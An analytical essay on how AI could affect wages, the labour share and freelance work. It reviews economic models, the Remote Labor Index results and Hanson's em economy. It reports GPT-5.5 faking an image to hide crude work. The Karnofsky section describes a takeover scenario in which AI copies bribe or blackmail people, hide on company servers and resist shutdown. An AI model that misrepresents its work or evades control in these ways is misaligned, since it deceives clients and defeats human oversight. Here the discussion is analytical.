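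Barnett's formula can allow for this if *L* is replaced with a mixture of human and AI labour that has a constant elasticity of substitution σ. With capital fixed, more AI raises the human wage as long as σ is below 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2.5 with the exponents used above. If capital grows in step with the mixture, the limit is 1/*c*, or 10. At an elasticity of 2, AI would therefore raise wages in both cases. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar threshold, above the range of existing estimates of the elasticity. In its model, AI reduces labour's share of income at any elasticity above 1, so wages can rise while the labour share falls.

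However, a constant elasticity implies that the value of an hour of human work rises without limit as AI becomes more abundant, which can't happen if an AI can do the same work for ten cents. Tabarrok's own example has this problem, because an AI that can do the work of two economists for ten cents an hour limits a human economist's wage to five cents an hour, however much better the AI is at programming. Uneven abilities protect wages only if some valuable work remains expensive or impossible for AI.

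Tabarrok believes that horses did badly because engines were close to perfect substitutes for them and about a hundred times better at everything. That was roughly true by 1960, but the tractors of the 1900s that Olmstead and Rhode describe were far from perfect substitutes. Engineers fixed their shortcomings one at a time, with smaller frames, better air filters and rubber tyres. An elasticity of substitution estimated from farms in 1910 would have been a poor guide to 1950, and the same may be true of applying estimates from today's workers to AI.

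His point about versatility is better. Farmers, unlike horses, can drive tractors, so new technology has repeatedly made people more productive, and they can move on to jobs such as managing teams of AIs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models this possibility. As AIs improve, people who are good at coordinating others move into AI teams and keep their jobs, while people who are mainly good at production drop out. But wages fall for both groups along the path the paper plots, and coordination protects jobs in the model only because AIs remain worse at it.

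### Buyers who want a person

Some customers care who does the work. In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would reach zero only if none of the money anyone spent ended up paying a person at any stage. A cup of coffee would have to involve no barista, roaster, trucker or farmer. When AI makes something cheaper, its customers have money left over, and Albrecht asks what they buy next. As goods became cheaper over the last century, Americans moved much of their spending to services, where workers receive more of each dollar. He cites research in which rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changes in prices explain less.

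He also cites experiments in which people valued an artwork more when they knew others couldn't have it. The premium was 44 percent for art made by humans and 21 percent for art made by AI. He then considers an extreme case in which AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and human labour makes up at least 30 percent of the cost of everything else. Labour would still receive at least 4.5 percent of total spending (0.15 × 0.30).

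Albrecht calls this a lower bound, but it is only as reliable as the two percentages he assumed. He is also answering a different claim from Barnett's. Demand for labour could be well above zero while wages were still too low to live on, or a 4.5 percent share could be plenty. If labour now receives 60 percent of income, a 4.5 percent share would equal today's total pay once the economy had grown about 13-fold.

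The economist Philip Trammell doubts that a taste for human work would sustain demand for it, and Albrecht presents his case fairly. He argues that AI would keep inventing new products that competed with human ones. Someone who went to a concert, for example, would miss some better entertainment made by AI. People would also invest more and spend more on other scarce things, such as beachfront land. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as other drinks appeared, even though plenty of people still liked it.

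Horses did keep a market of this kind. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses, a fifth of the number of horses and mules on its farms in 1918, and almost all of them were for recreation. People probably want other people's company and attention more than they want horses', so the human market should be larger. But its customers need money to spend. If people had only their wages and spent part of them on goods made by AI, that money would go to the owners of the AIs, and human workers would get it back only if those owners hired people or paid taxes. This reply therefore depends on who owns the AIs as well as on what people prefer.

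### Restrepo's economy after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, which may include hospitality and the arts, does not.

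All bottleneck work ends up automated, because output would otherwise be limited by the number of people. Some supplementary work may stay in human hands, but only where people do it for less than the computing would cost. In the simplest case, in which all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = p · (Q + C)

where *Q* is the economy's total computing power, *C* is the computing power that would be needed to reproduce all human work, and *p* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns *p* times the computing that their work saves. So wages stay above zero, but they stop growing with the economy. When *Q* equals *C*, labour receives half of all income. When *Q* is 99 times *C*, labour receives 1 percent, at the same wage. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and a possible 10^54 for all future computers. With eight billion people,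 labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

He explains why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may go on producing both goods, and its costs then set the prices. AI would be in the position of the large country. The ditch-digger's pay, likewise, depended entirely on the price of having a machine do the work.

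Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before any automation. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wages. If workers in the AI economy earned less than that on average, moving some of them to the zone would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them.

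The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the zone has to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo and Barnett disagree on this point. In Barnett's formula, multiplying labour and capital by 100 leaves the wage unchanged if there is no fixed resource (*c* equal to zero). Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. That is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help those who rent.

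In a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". They argue that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit production, and that the proof compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. They also doubt that owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying workers what their work was worth. But they expect the change to be slow in some areas, citing a study of jobs that computer vision can already do. It found that in many cases people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

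*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if machines can never do some essential job at any price. It starts from Moravec's observation that movement and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard for computers. If output depends on cognitive work raised to the power 1 − β and physical work raised to the power β, and only people can do some essential part of the physical work, labour's share of income settles at β. With β at 0.3, workers would receive 30 percent of income however large the economy became, and their wages would grow as fast as the economy. Restrepo's result for the labour share therefore depends on robots eventually being able to do every essential physical task.

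The path to full automation also matters to the people living through it. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. If automation depends instead on an undiscovered algorithm, people whose skills are still needed can earn large premiums until someone finds it, and then their pay drops at once. He notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after full automation "we would not be missed".

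## Freelance projects done by AI, and workers' share of income

An economy that does not need human workers is still hypothetical, but researchers have begun to measure how much paid work AI can take over. One of the most direct measurements uses freelance projects that professionals have already completed.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The researchers work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. They collected most of the projects from 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of 41 dollars for each sample of past work. The professionals who had done the 240 projects reported that the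 work took over 6,000 hours and cost 143,991 dollars in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work by itself. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version. They decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Their majority verdict counts towards the automation rate.

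The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time in the first round. Agreeing was fairly easy because almost all of the AI work was bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The six were worth 1,720 dollars in total, an average of 287, compared with about 600 for the whole set. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, images, written reports and code for interactive charts.

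The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models did better in July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a much higher result for its new model Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
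|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent instead of 15.8 because testing was interrupted. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-citizens from using the model, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had evaluated only 218 projects before the suspension, so 16.1 percent means 35 successes. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, shows 15.8 percent, which fits 38 successes out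 of 240. Presumably the testers ran the other 22 projects once access returned, and three passed.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) found that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticised their drafts. The spending limit also rose from 30 dollars a project to 50, or 150 for Fable 5. However, Opus 4.5 scored under 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the later increase.

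The top score grew about 16-fold in 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. That pace can't last, because two more doublings from 41.3 percent would take the score above 100 percent. The last projects may also be the hardest.

### What an accepted project costs

The automation rate does not include cost. Mazeika and colleagues measure that separately, with a figure they call autoflation:

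autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using only people)

Suppose three projects cost 200 dollars each when people do them. An AI completes one for 50 dollars and fails at the other two. The total falls from 600 dollars to 450, so autoflation is 25 percent. This leaves out the money spent on the AI's failed attempts. A client who tried the AI on all three projects at 50 dollars each, then paid people to do the two it failed, would spend 550 dollars and save only 8 percent. Autoflation therefore measures what clients could save if they knew in advance which projects an AI could do.

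If Fable 5 spent its full budget of 150 dollars on every project and passed 15.8 percent of them, each accepted project would cost about 950 dollars in computing, counting failed attempts. That is more than the professionals' average price of 600 dollars. With the same budget and a pass rate of 41.3 percent, the cost would fall to about 360 dollars. These are upper limits, since the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most runs would end before reaching it. Computing is also becoming cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a lower price for the new model than for the previous version.

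The average project took a professional 29 hours, so even a successful run that used the whole 150 dollars would cost only about five dollars for each hour of human work it replaced. The professionals charged about 20 dollars an hour. Five dollars is far more than the ten cents an hour in the earlier ditch-digger example, but it's low enough to compete with many freelancers if clients can predict which projects will succeed.

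Clients also have to check the work, which can be difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges, but the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the model in the right software to notice. An ordinary client might not have that software, or a professional's version to compare the work with.

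### Projects and whole jobs

The index covers a narrow range of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork, anything that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's position in search results). Judges had to be able to see or hear the results in a web browser, so the index leans towards multimedia.

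The automation rate also doesn't count partial help, so an agent that does nine-tenths of an animation fails even if a freelancer could finish the rest in an afternoon. The rate can therefore understate how useful AI is to workers and overstate how close it is to holding a job. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change professions more than replace them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

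Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the marks on average, which leaves somebody else to find and fix the rest. The models had to find the context for these tasks themselves, whereas the freelance briefs supply it. Epoch then tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

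### Demand for freelancers

If AI can do a growing share of freelance projects, clients should be buying fewer of them from people, and there is some evidence that they are. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 and found that demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. If clients think AI has narrowed the gap between good and average freelancers, they have more reason to choose the cheaper one.

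Small jobs have declined most. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing contracts of 500 dollars or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are that small. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1 percent, so AI may not be the only cause. Contracts for generative AI and creative production, however, rose by 90 percent in a year, although their average value fell by 13 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but it is compatible with Huxiu's figures, because a type of project can pay more than others even as its average value falls.

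### Physical work

General-purpose robots are much further behind than software. The same AI models can now control robots to some extent, at least in simulation. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test with two simulated robot arms. Anthropic ran that test itself. A simulation also avoids many problems that factories have to pay for, such as worn joints and damaged parts.

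BMW reported that in 2025 a humanoid robot from the American company Figure placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding on a production line at its South Carolina plant. This took about 1,250 hours, or roughly 50 seconds per part. The robot's body could in principle do many jobs, but on this line it repeated a single one, as ordinary industrial robots have done for decades. To replace factory workers in general, it would have to switch between tasks and deal with whatever went wrong, at a lower cost than the workers.

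Specialised machines might replace people first. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). A robotaxi can't stack shelves, but many machines that each do one job could together replace people entirely, although engineers would have to automate each job separately. Horses were replaced in this way, by tractors on farms and by other vehicles in cities.

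### The falling labour share

Effects too scattered to appear in any one industry might still show up in workers' share of income. In the United States, that share fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the second quarter it fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The 1960 figure was the highest in the series, so starting there makes the decline look as large as possible. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the steady share of around 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

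Most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent, so at least nine of the 13.4 percentage points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the recent gains in productivity also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring and capital spending.

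AI could be lowering workers' share of income now, either because companies are using it to replace workers or because the companies that sell it are earning large profits with few employees. Replacing workers would probably raise revenue per worker across the economy. But the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were both flat outside the seven largest technology companies (Linford, 2026, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*).

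That makes the second way more likely. Suppose workers receive 54 of every 100 dollars of income. AI companies then add two dollars of new income and pay 40 cents of it in wages. Workers now receive 54.4 dollars out of 102, or 53.3 percent, so the labour share has fallen by 0.7 points without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. Daco likewise says that AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer firms. The investment is large enough to matter, since net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of about 450 billion dollars in summer 2026, up from about 50 billion a year through 2023.

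Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. AI may have contributed to the latest drop in workers' share of income, but a fall of 0.9 points in one quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Daco also blames inflation driven by oil prices for the recent stagnation in real pay. AI's contribution to the decline since 1960 is therefore probably small, and may have come more from AI suppliers' profits than from job losses.

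### How much this reveals about full substitution

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026 and that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age had jobs. But these figures are a poor guide to future employment, just as the number of farm horses in 1918 was a poor guide to how many farms would later need.

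Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to replace human labour more fully than earlier machines did. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have general skills, so it could learn new jobs as they arose. This argument is plausible, and it weakens the reply that people can always move to new kinds of work. But it applies only to an agent that can do all of that work, and the best one still fails at most of the 240 projects. Even a perfect score could reflect skill at these kinds of project rather than a general ability to learn jobs.

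Much of the economy has no comparable test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the official list of American occupations and found reasonable coverage for only 208 of 923, including just 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. The freelance results are good evidence that AI can replace people in a fast-growing part of computer work. To support a claim about all work, researchers would also need to test agents in jobs that involve colleagues, customers and physical objects, and count the cost of failures and supervision.

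## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Barnett and Restrepo treat AI labour as a quantity that grows until it far exceeds human labour. Robin Hanson has worked out who the artificial workers might be, who would pay to make them and how little they would work for. His workers are emulated human brains, or "ems". He called them "uploads" in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) and described their society in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain piece by piece before they understood it well enough to write an equally intelligent program. It now looks as if the program will come first, but much of his economics doesn't depend on the order.

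### One lawyer and her copies

The 1994 essay describes a hypothetical contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to finance a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, while the copy would start with her skills and memories and a debt for its computer. She may agree if the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to make the repayments and still have a life worth living. The copy can then make the same decision, and so can its copies.

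Each extra copy of an uploaded lawyer lowers lawyers' wages. Suppose human lawyers earn 60 dollars an hour, the computer and power for a copy cost 2 dollars an hour, and the uploaded lawyer insists on another 3 dollars for herself. Copying continues until the wage falls to 5 dollars. If another uploaded lawyer is just as good and will accept 1 dollar on top of the running costs, the wage falls to 3 dollars, and soon almost every lawyer is a copy of that one. There are then more lawyers than ever, but human lawyers have lost their jobs.

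A few willing uploads are enough to start this, if they don't band together to keep wages up. *The Age of Em* estimates that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers had scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Brilliant ems would earn little more than dull ones, because they cost no more to copy. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

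Training would become cheap too. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expects employers to train a few machine minds intensively and copy the best. If a million copies were made, a ten-million-dollar course would add only ten dollars to the cost of each. Investors would prefer to copy flexible, cooperative people who could bear a hard life, so the population might consist of trillions of copies of a few docile minds.

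Hanson expected some delays before uploads replaced human workers. Early uploads would have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Identical workers might be less creative than a varied group, and people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time.

### How machines first raise wages and then lower them

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds copying to a formula much like Barnett's:

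Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ, where L = H + U

Output *Y* and technology *A* are as before, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. Labour *L* is the sum of human work *H* and the work *U* of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Ordinary computers only make workers more productive.

At first an intelligent machine costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one and *U* is zero. The wage is then α*Y*/*H*, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers increase output, so they raise wages.

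Anyone who buys an intelligent machine has to earn interest on its price *P* and make up for the fall in that price:

required earnings per year = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) · P

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 35 percent a year. At 10 percent interest, a machine that costs 200,000 dollars must earn 90,000 dollars a year, and one that costs 100,000 must earn 45,000. Once the required earnings drop to the human wage, investors start building machines, and they keep building until the two are equal. From then on the wage halves every two years, along with computer prices.

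Growth speeds up at the same point, because factories can now make labour. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with population growth of 1.5 percent a year and technological progress of 1 percent. Before the change, output grows by

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

Afterwards labour gets cheaper as computers do, so its exponent joins theirs to make 0.27:

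(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

The last two rows of the table follow from the same formulas.

| | Before intelligent machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wage | rises 2.8% a year | halves every 2 years |
| Number of intelligent machines | none | doubles about every 10 months |

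Growth stays fast under most changes to the model, but the prediction that wages fall is less robust. If people keep a 5 percent share of output because customers want a human to serve them, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it. Albrecht relies on a similar preference for human work.

Hanson also considers a version in which machines take over one type of job after another, which could still happen quickly. If people's advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

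He describes these estimates as conservative. In another version, technology improves with experience, and growth accelerates without limit once the human exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.24. However, he assumes that factories can produce machines instantly, that nothing wears out and that computer prices keep halving on schedule. If they halved every four years instead, growth after the change would be about 25 percent a year.

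### A doubling time from past eras

Hanson's more dramatic forecast, of an economy that doubles every few weeks, comes mainly from history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. In the version Hanson prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed, and under industry the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. Output therefore grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and industrial growth is about 140 times faster than farming growth. Human hunting economies also grew about 150 times faster than animal brains had. If the next speed-up resembles one of these, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

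That range is much too narrow. Hanson fitted another curve to the same data, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and it gave doubling times from 18 days to four years. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave one month to four years. The IEEE Spectrum essay concludes that the economy would double in "a week to a month", but dividing its starting doubling time of 15 years by its predicted speed-up of 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months.

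The preferred curve has also predicted badly. When Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it forecast 22-fold growth over the next century, while the other curve forecast 35-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred curve also implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years early in this century. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the doubling took from 2000 to 2019.

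A larger problem is that there have been only two changes of era in human output, or three if animal brains are included. Two or three examples are little evidence of how much the next speed-up might vary, or whether there will be one. The older data are also weak; Hanson calls the figures for animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

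The same history also fits a curve with no separate eras. Roodman estimates that each doubling of output has raised its growth rate by nearly half. If his curve is extended, it reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, he takes this as a sign that output could increase enormously or collapse. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar curve in 1960 to predict an infinite human population on 13 November 2026.

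Growth may not be exponential even within an era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount, not a constant percentage. If productivity started at 100 and rose by 2 each year, it would take 50 years to double and another 100 years to double again. The finding concerns productivity, not total output, but it weakens the case for assigning each era its own doubling time.

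Hanson's dates have varied too. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used a model of investment to put rapid growth about a century and a half away. The 2001 paper cited a median forecast, with large uncertainties, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which did not happen. History is therefore decent evidence that growth rates can change greatly, but almost no evidence about the next doubling time.

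### What monthly doubling would require

For *The Age of Em*, Hanson settled on an economy whose output doubles every month. At that rate, output would grow 4,096-fold (2^12) in a year. With a doubling time of 15 years, the same growth would take 180 years.

He supports the figure with an engineering estimate, which Caplan quotes in a critical review on Econlib (2016). Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. But the other half includes motors and electronics, which depend on mines, refineries and chip factories. All of those, and the power supply, would also have to double every month.

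Caplan objects that zoning laws, scarce resources or any essential task that ems did badly would hold growth back. The economists Aghion and Jones argue more generally that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If chip factories took two years to build, for example, ems could not keep doubling the number of chips every month, however many engineers they copied. They could design factories that were quicker to build, but they would also have to find a way around every other bottleneck.

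Energy also limits growth. People use about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month, it would exceed that sunlight after about 13 months. More efficient computers, which Hanson expects ems to use, would postpone this. He also expects the whole em era to last only a year or two of ordinary time. Even so, the 18-month doubling time in his 2001 model is easier to defend than one month, because it doesn't require every supply chain to double within weeks.

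### Living on investments

Hanson expects people to stop earning wages but become richer, because they would own the land, companies and patents from which the em economy grew. In his 1994 essay, he advises readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and property before wages fall. Ems would use some of their wages to repay loans, so people who held shares in the lenders would profit from the ems' work.

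People's share of total wealth would still shrink. They would spend part of their returns, while competition would favour ems who reinvested everything in more copies, skills and equipment. Suppose people own everything at the start, and total wealth doubles twelve times a year while human wealth doubles ten times. After one year, people are 1,024 times richer and own a quarter of all wealth. After two years, they are about a million times richer and own a sixteenth. Hanson calls this outcome "a rich but marginalized lineage".

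These figures are totals, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says only that humans would be rich "collectively". In the example, $1,000 invested at the start would become about a million within a year, but someone with nothing to invest would still have nothing. Someone who had to sell their investments to buy food in the first months would miss most of the gains. Hanson suggested taxing uploads and compensating anyone who would otherwise lose.

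Owning wealth is also different from controlling it. Caplan thinks Hanson's humans would be in charge, much as shareholders are. Hanson replied to a reader below the review by pointing to how much control shareholders have over public companies today, evidently meaning that they have little. Typical ems would think 1,000 times faster than people, so if a human board took a week to make a decision, the wait would feel like 19 years to them. Hanson expects fast minds to fill key positions of authority, so people could keep their wealth and still suffer much of what the literature calls displacement.

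### Why ems might respect human property

Hanson thinks ems might spare people for the same reasons that people rarely kill retirees and take their savings, though retirees are too weak to stop them. Ems would rely on the same courts and banks as humans, so seizing human property would threaten their own, and many would have personal ties to people. The 1994 essay makes a similar comparison with height. Short people don't murder tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group might be next.

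The essay adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart. It therefore recommends letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warns against banishing them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. But the society in *The Age of Em* is not very integrated, which by Hanson's own reasoning makes it fairly dangerous. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities while people live elsewhere, and ems are grateful to people but don't respect them.

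Caplan also objects that the speed of ems would put human property at risk. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it. If a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40 percent. The 0.5 percent is invented, and the generations would not be independent, since each would inherit the laws and habits of the one before. Still, em institutions would have to last about a thousand years of em experience to protect people for one human year, and few human legal systems have protected the same owners for that long.

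Caplan doubts that it would come to this, because he expects employers to copy only obedient minds. In another Econlib post (2016), he argues that most ems would effectively be slaves, since people would choose which brains to copy and the law wouldn't regard the copies as human. Hanson replies in *The Age of Em* that slavery would bring owners little profit when free ems already work for barely more than they cost to run. Low profits might discourage people from enslaving ems, but wouldn't make enslaved ems more loyal.

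### Karnofsky's count of copies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers what a large population of AIs could do if it turned against people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The training computers could therefore provide

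10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware, so their number could soon reach billions.

Karnofsky's AIs don't need to be smarter than people. They could bribe, persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. From a secure base they could develop weapons, build robots or break into other computers. Switching them off would be difficult if people noticed the danger only after the AIs had such a base.

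The number of copies depends on how much computing it takes to train a model compared with running it, and present methods suggest a much lower ratio than Karnofsky's. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about six calculations per parameter to learn from each token (a word or part of a word) and two to write one, so training on one token takes as much computing as writing three. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly what some large open models of 2025 used, could write 90 trillion with the same computing. At ten tokens a second, that is about 285,000 years of work, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Companies also train models by trial and error, which uses more computing and so raises the number of copies, and they can run copies on far more hardware than they used for training. An AI population in the hundreds of millions is therefore possible, but it need not appear as soon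 as training ends.

Karnofsky also supposes that each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, and that together they could build an economy as large as the human one. But their income would not grow in proportion to their number, for the same reason as in Hanson's example of the lawyers. Three hundred million extra programmers would lower programmers' pay, perhaps to little more than the cost of running them. The first copies could make large profits, but later ones would have less to spend on a takeover.

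The two disagree most about coordination. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs work together against people and leaves the reasons for later essays, so his argument concerns what they could do if they tried. Hanson's comparison with short people gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because members of a large group usually have closer ties to outsiders than to one another. But copies of one mind have far more in common than short people do, and Hanson expects ems to trust their copies more than people trust their families. In his economy, about 1,000 families of copies compete. Karnofsky's example starts with hundreds of millions of copies of a single system, which could act together much more easily.

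### Trained models in place of ems

*The Age of Em* predicts that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, but trained models are already completing freelance projects, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's economics of copying mostly applies to trained models too. A company can copy a trained model as easily as Hanson's investors could copy a lawyer, and competition pushes the price of its work towards the cost of running it. The 2001 growth model applies to any machine that can replace a worker. In a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (1998) said that its results were the same whether or not the machines were slaves.

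A company doesn't have to offer trained models a life worth living, so the lawyer's extra 3 dollars disappears and prices might fall even lower. In the em economy, the labour share rises because ems earn wages, but a trained model's earnings go to the company that owns it. Those earnings count as income from capital, and people benefit only through shares, taxes or lower prices. The 1994 essay advises holding diversified investments in this case, as it does for uploads.

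The transition might be less abrupt with trained models than with ems. The IEEE Spectrum essay compares human jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. An em can do almost anything that its original could, so if ems were the cheapest intelligent machines, a small further fall in their cost would flood a wide plateau of jobs at once. Trained models have more uneven abilities, so they are more likely to flood one valley after another, as in Hanson's version with many types of job.

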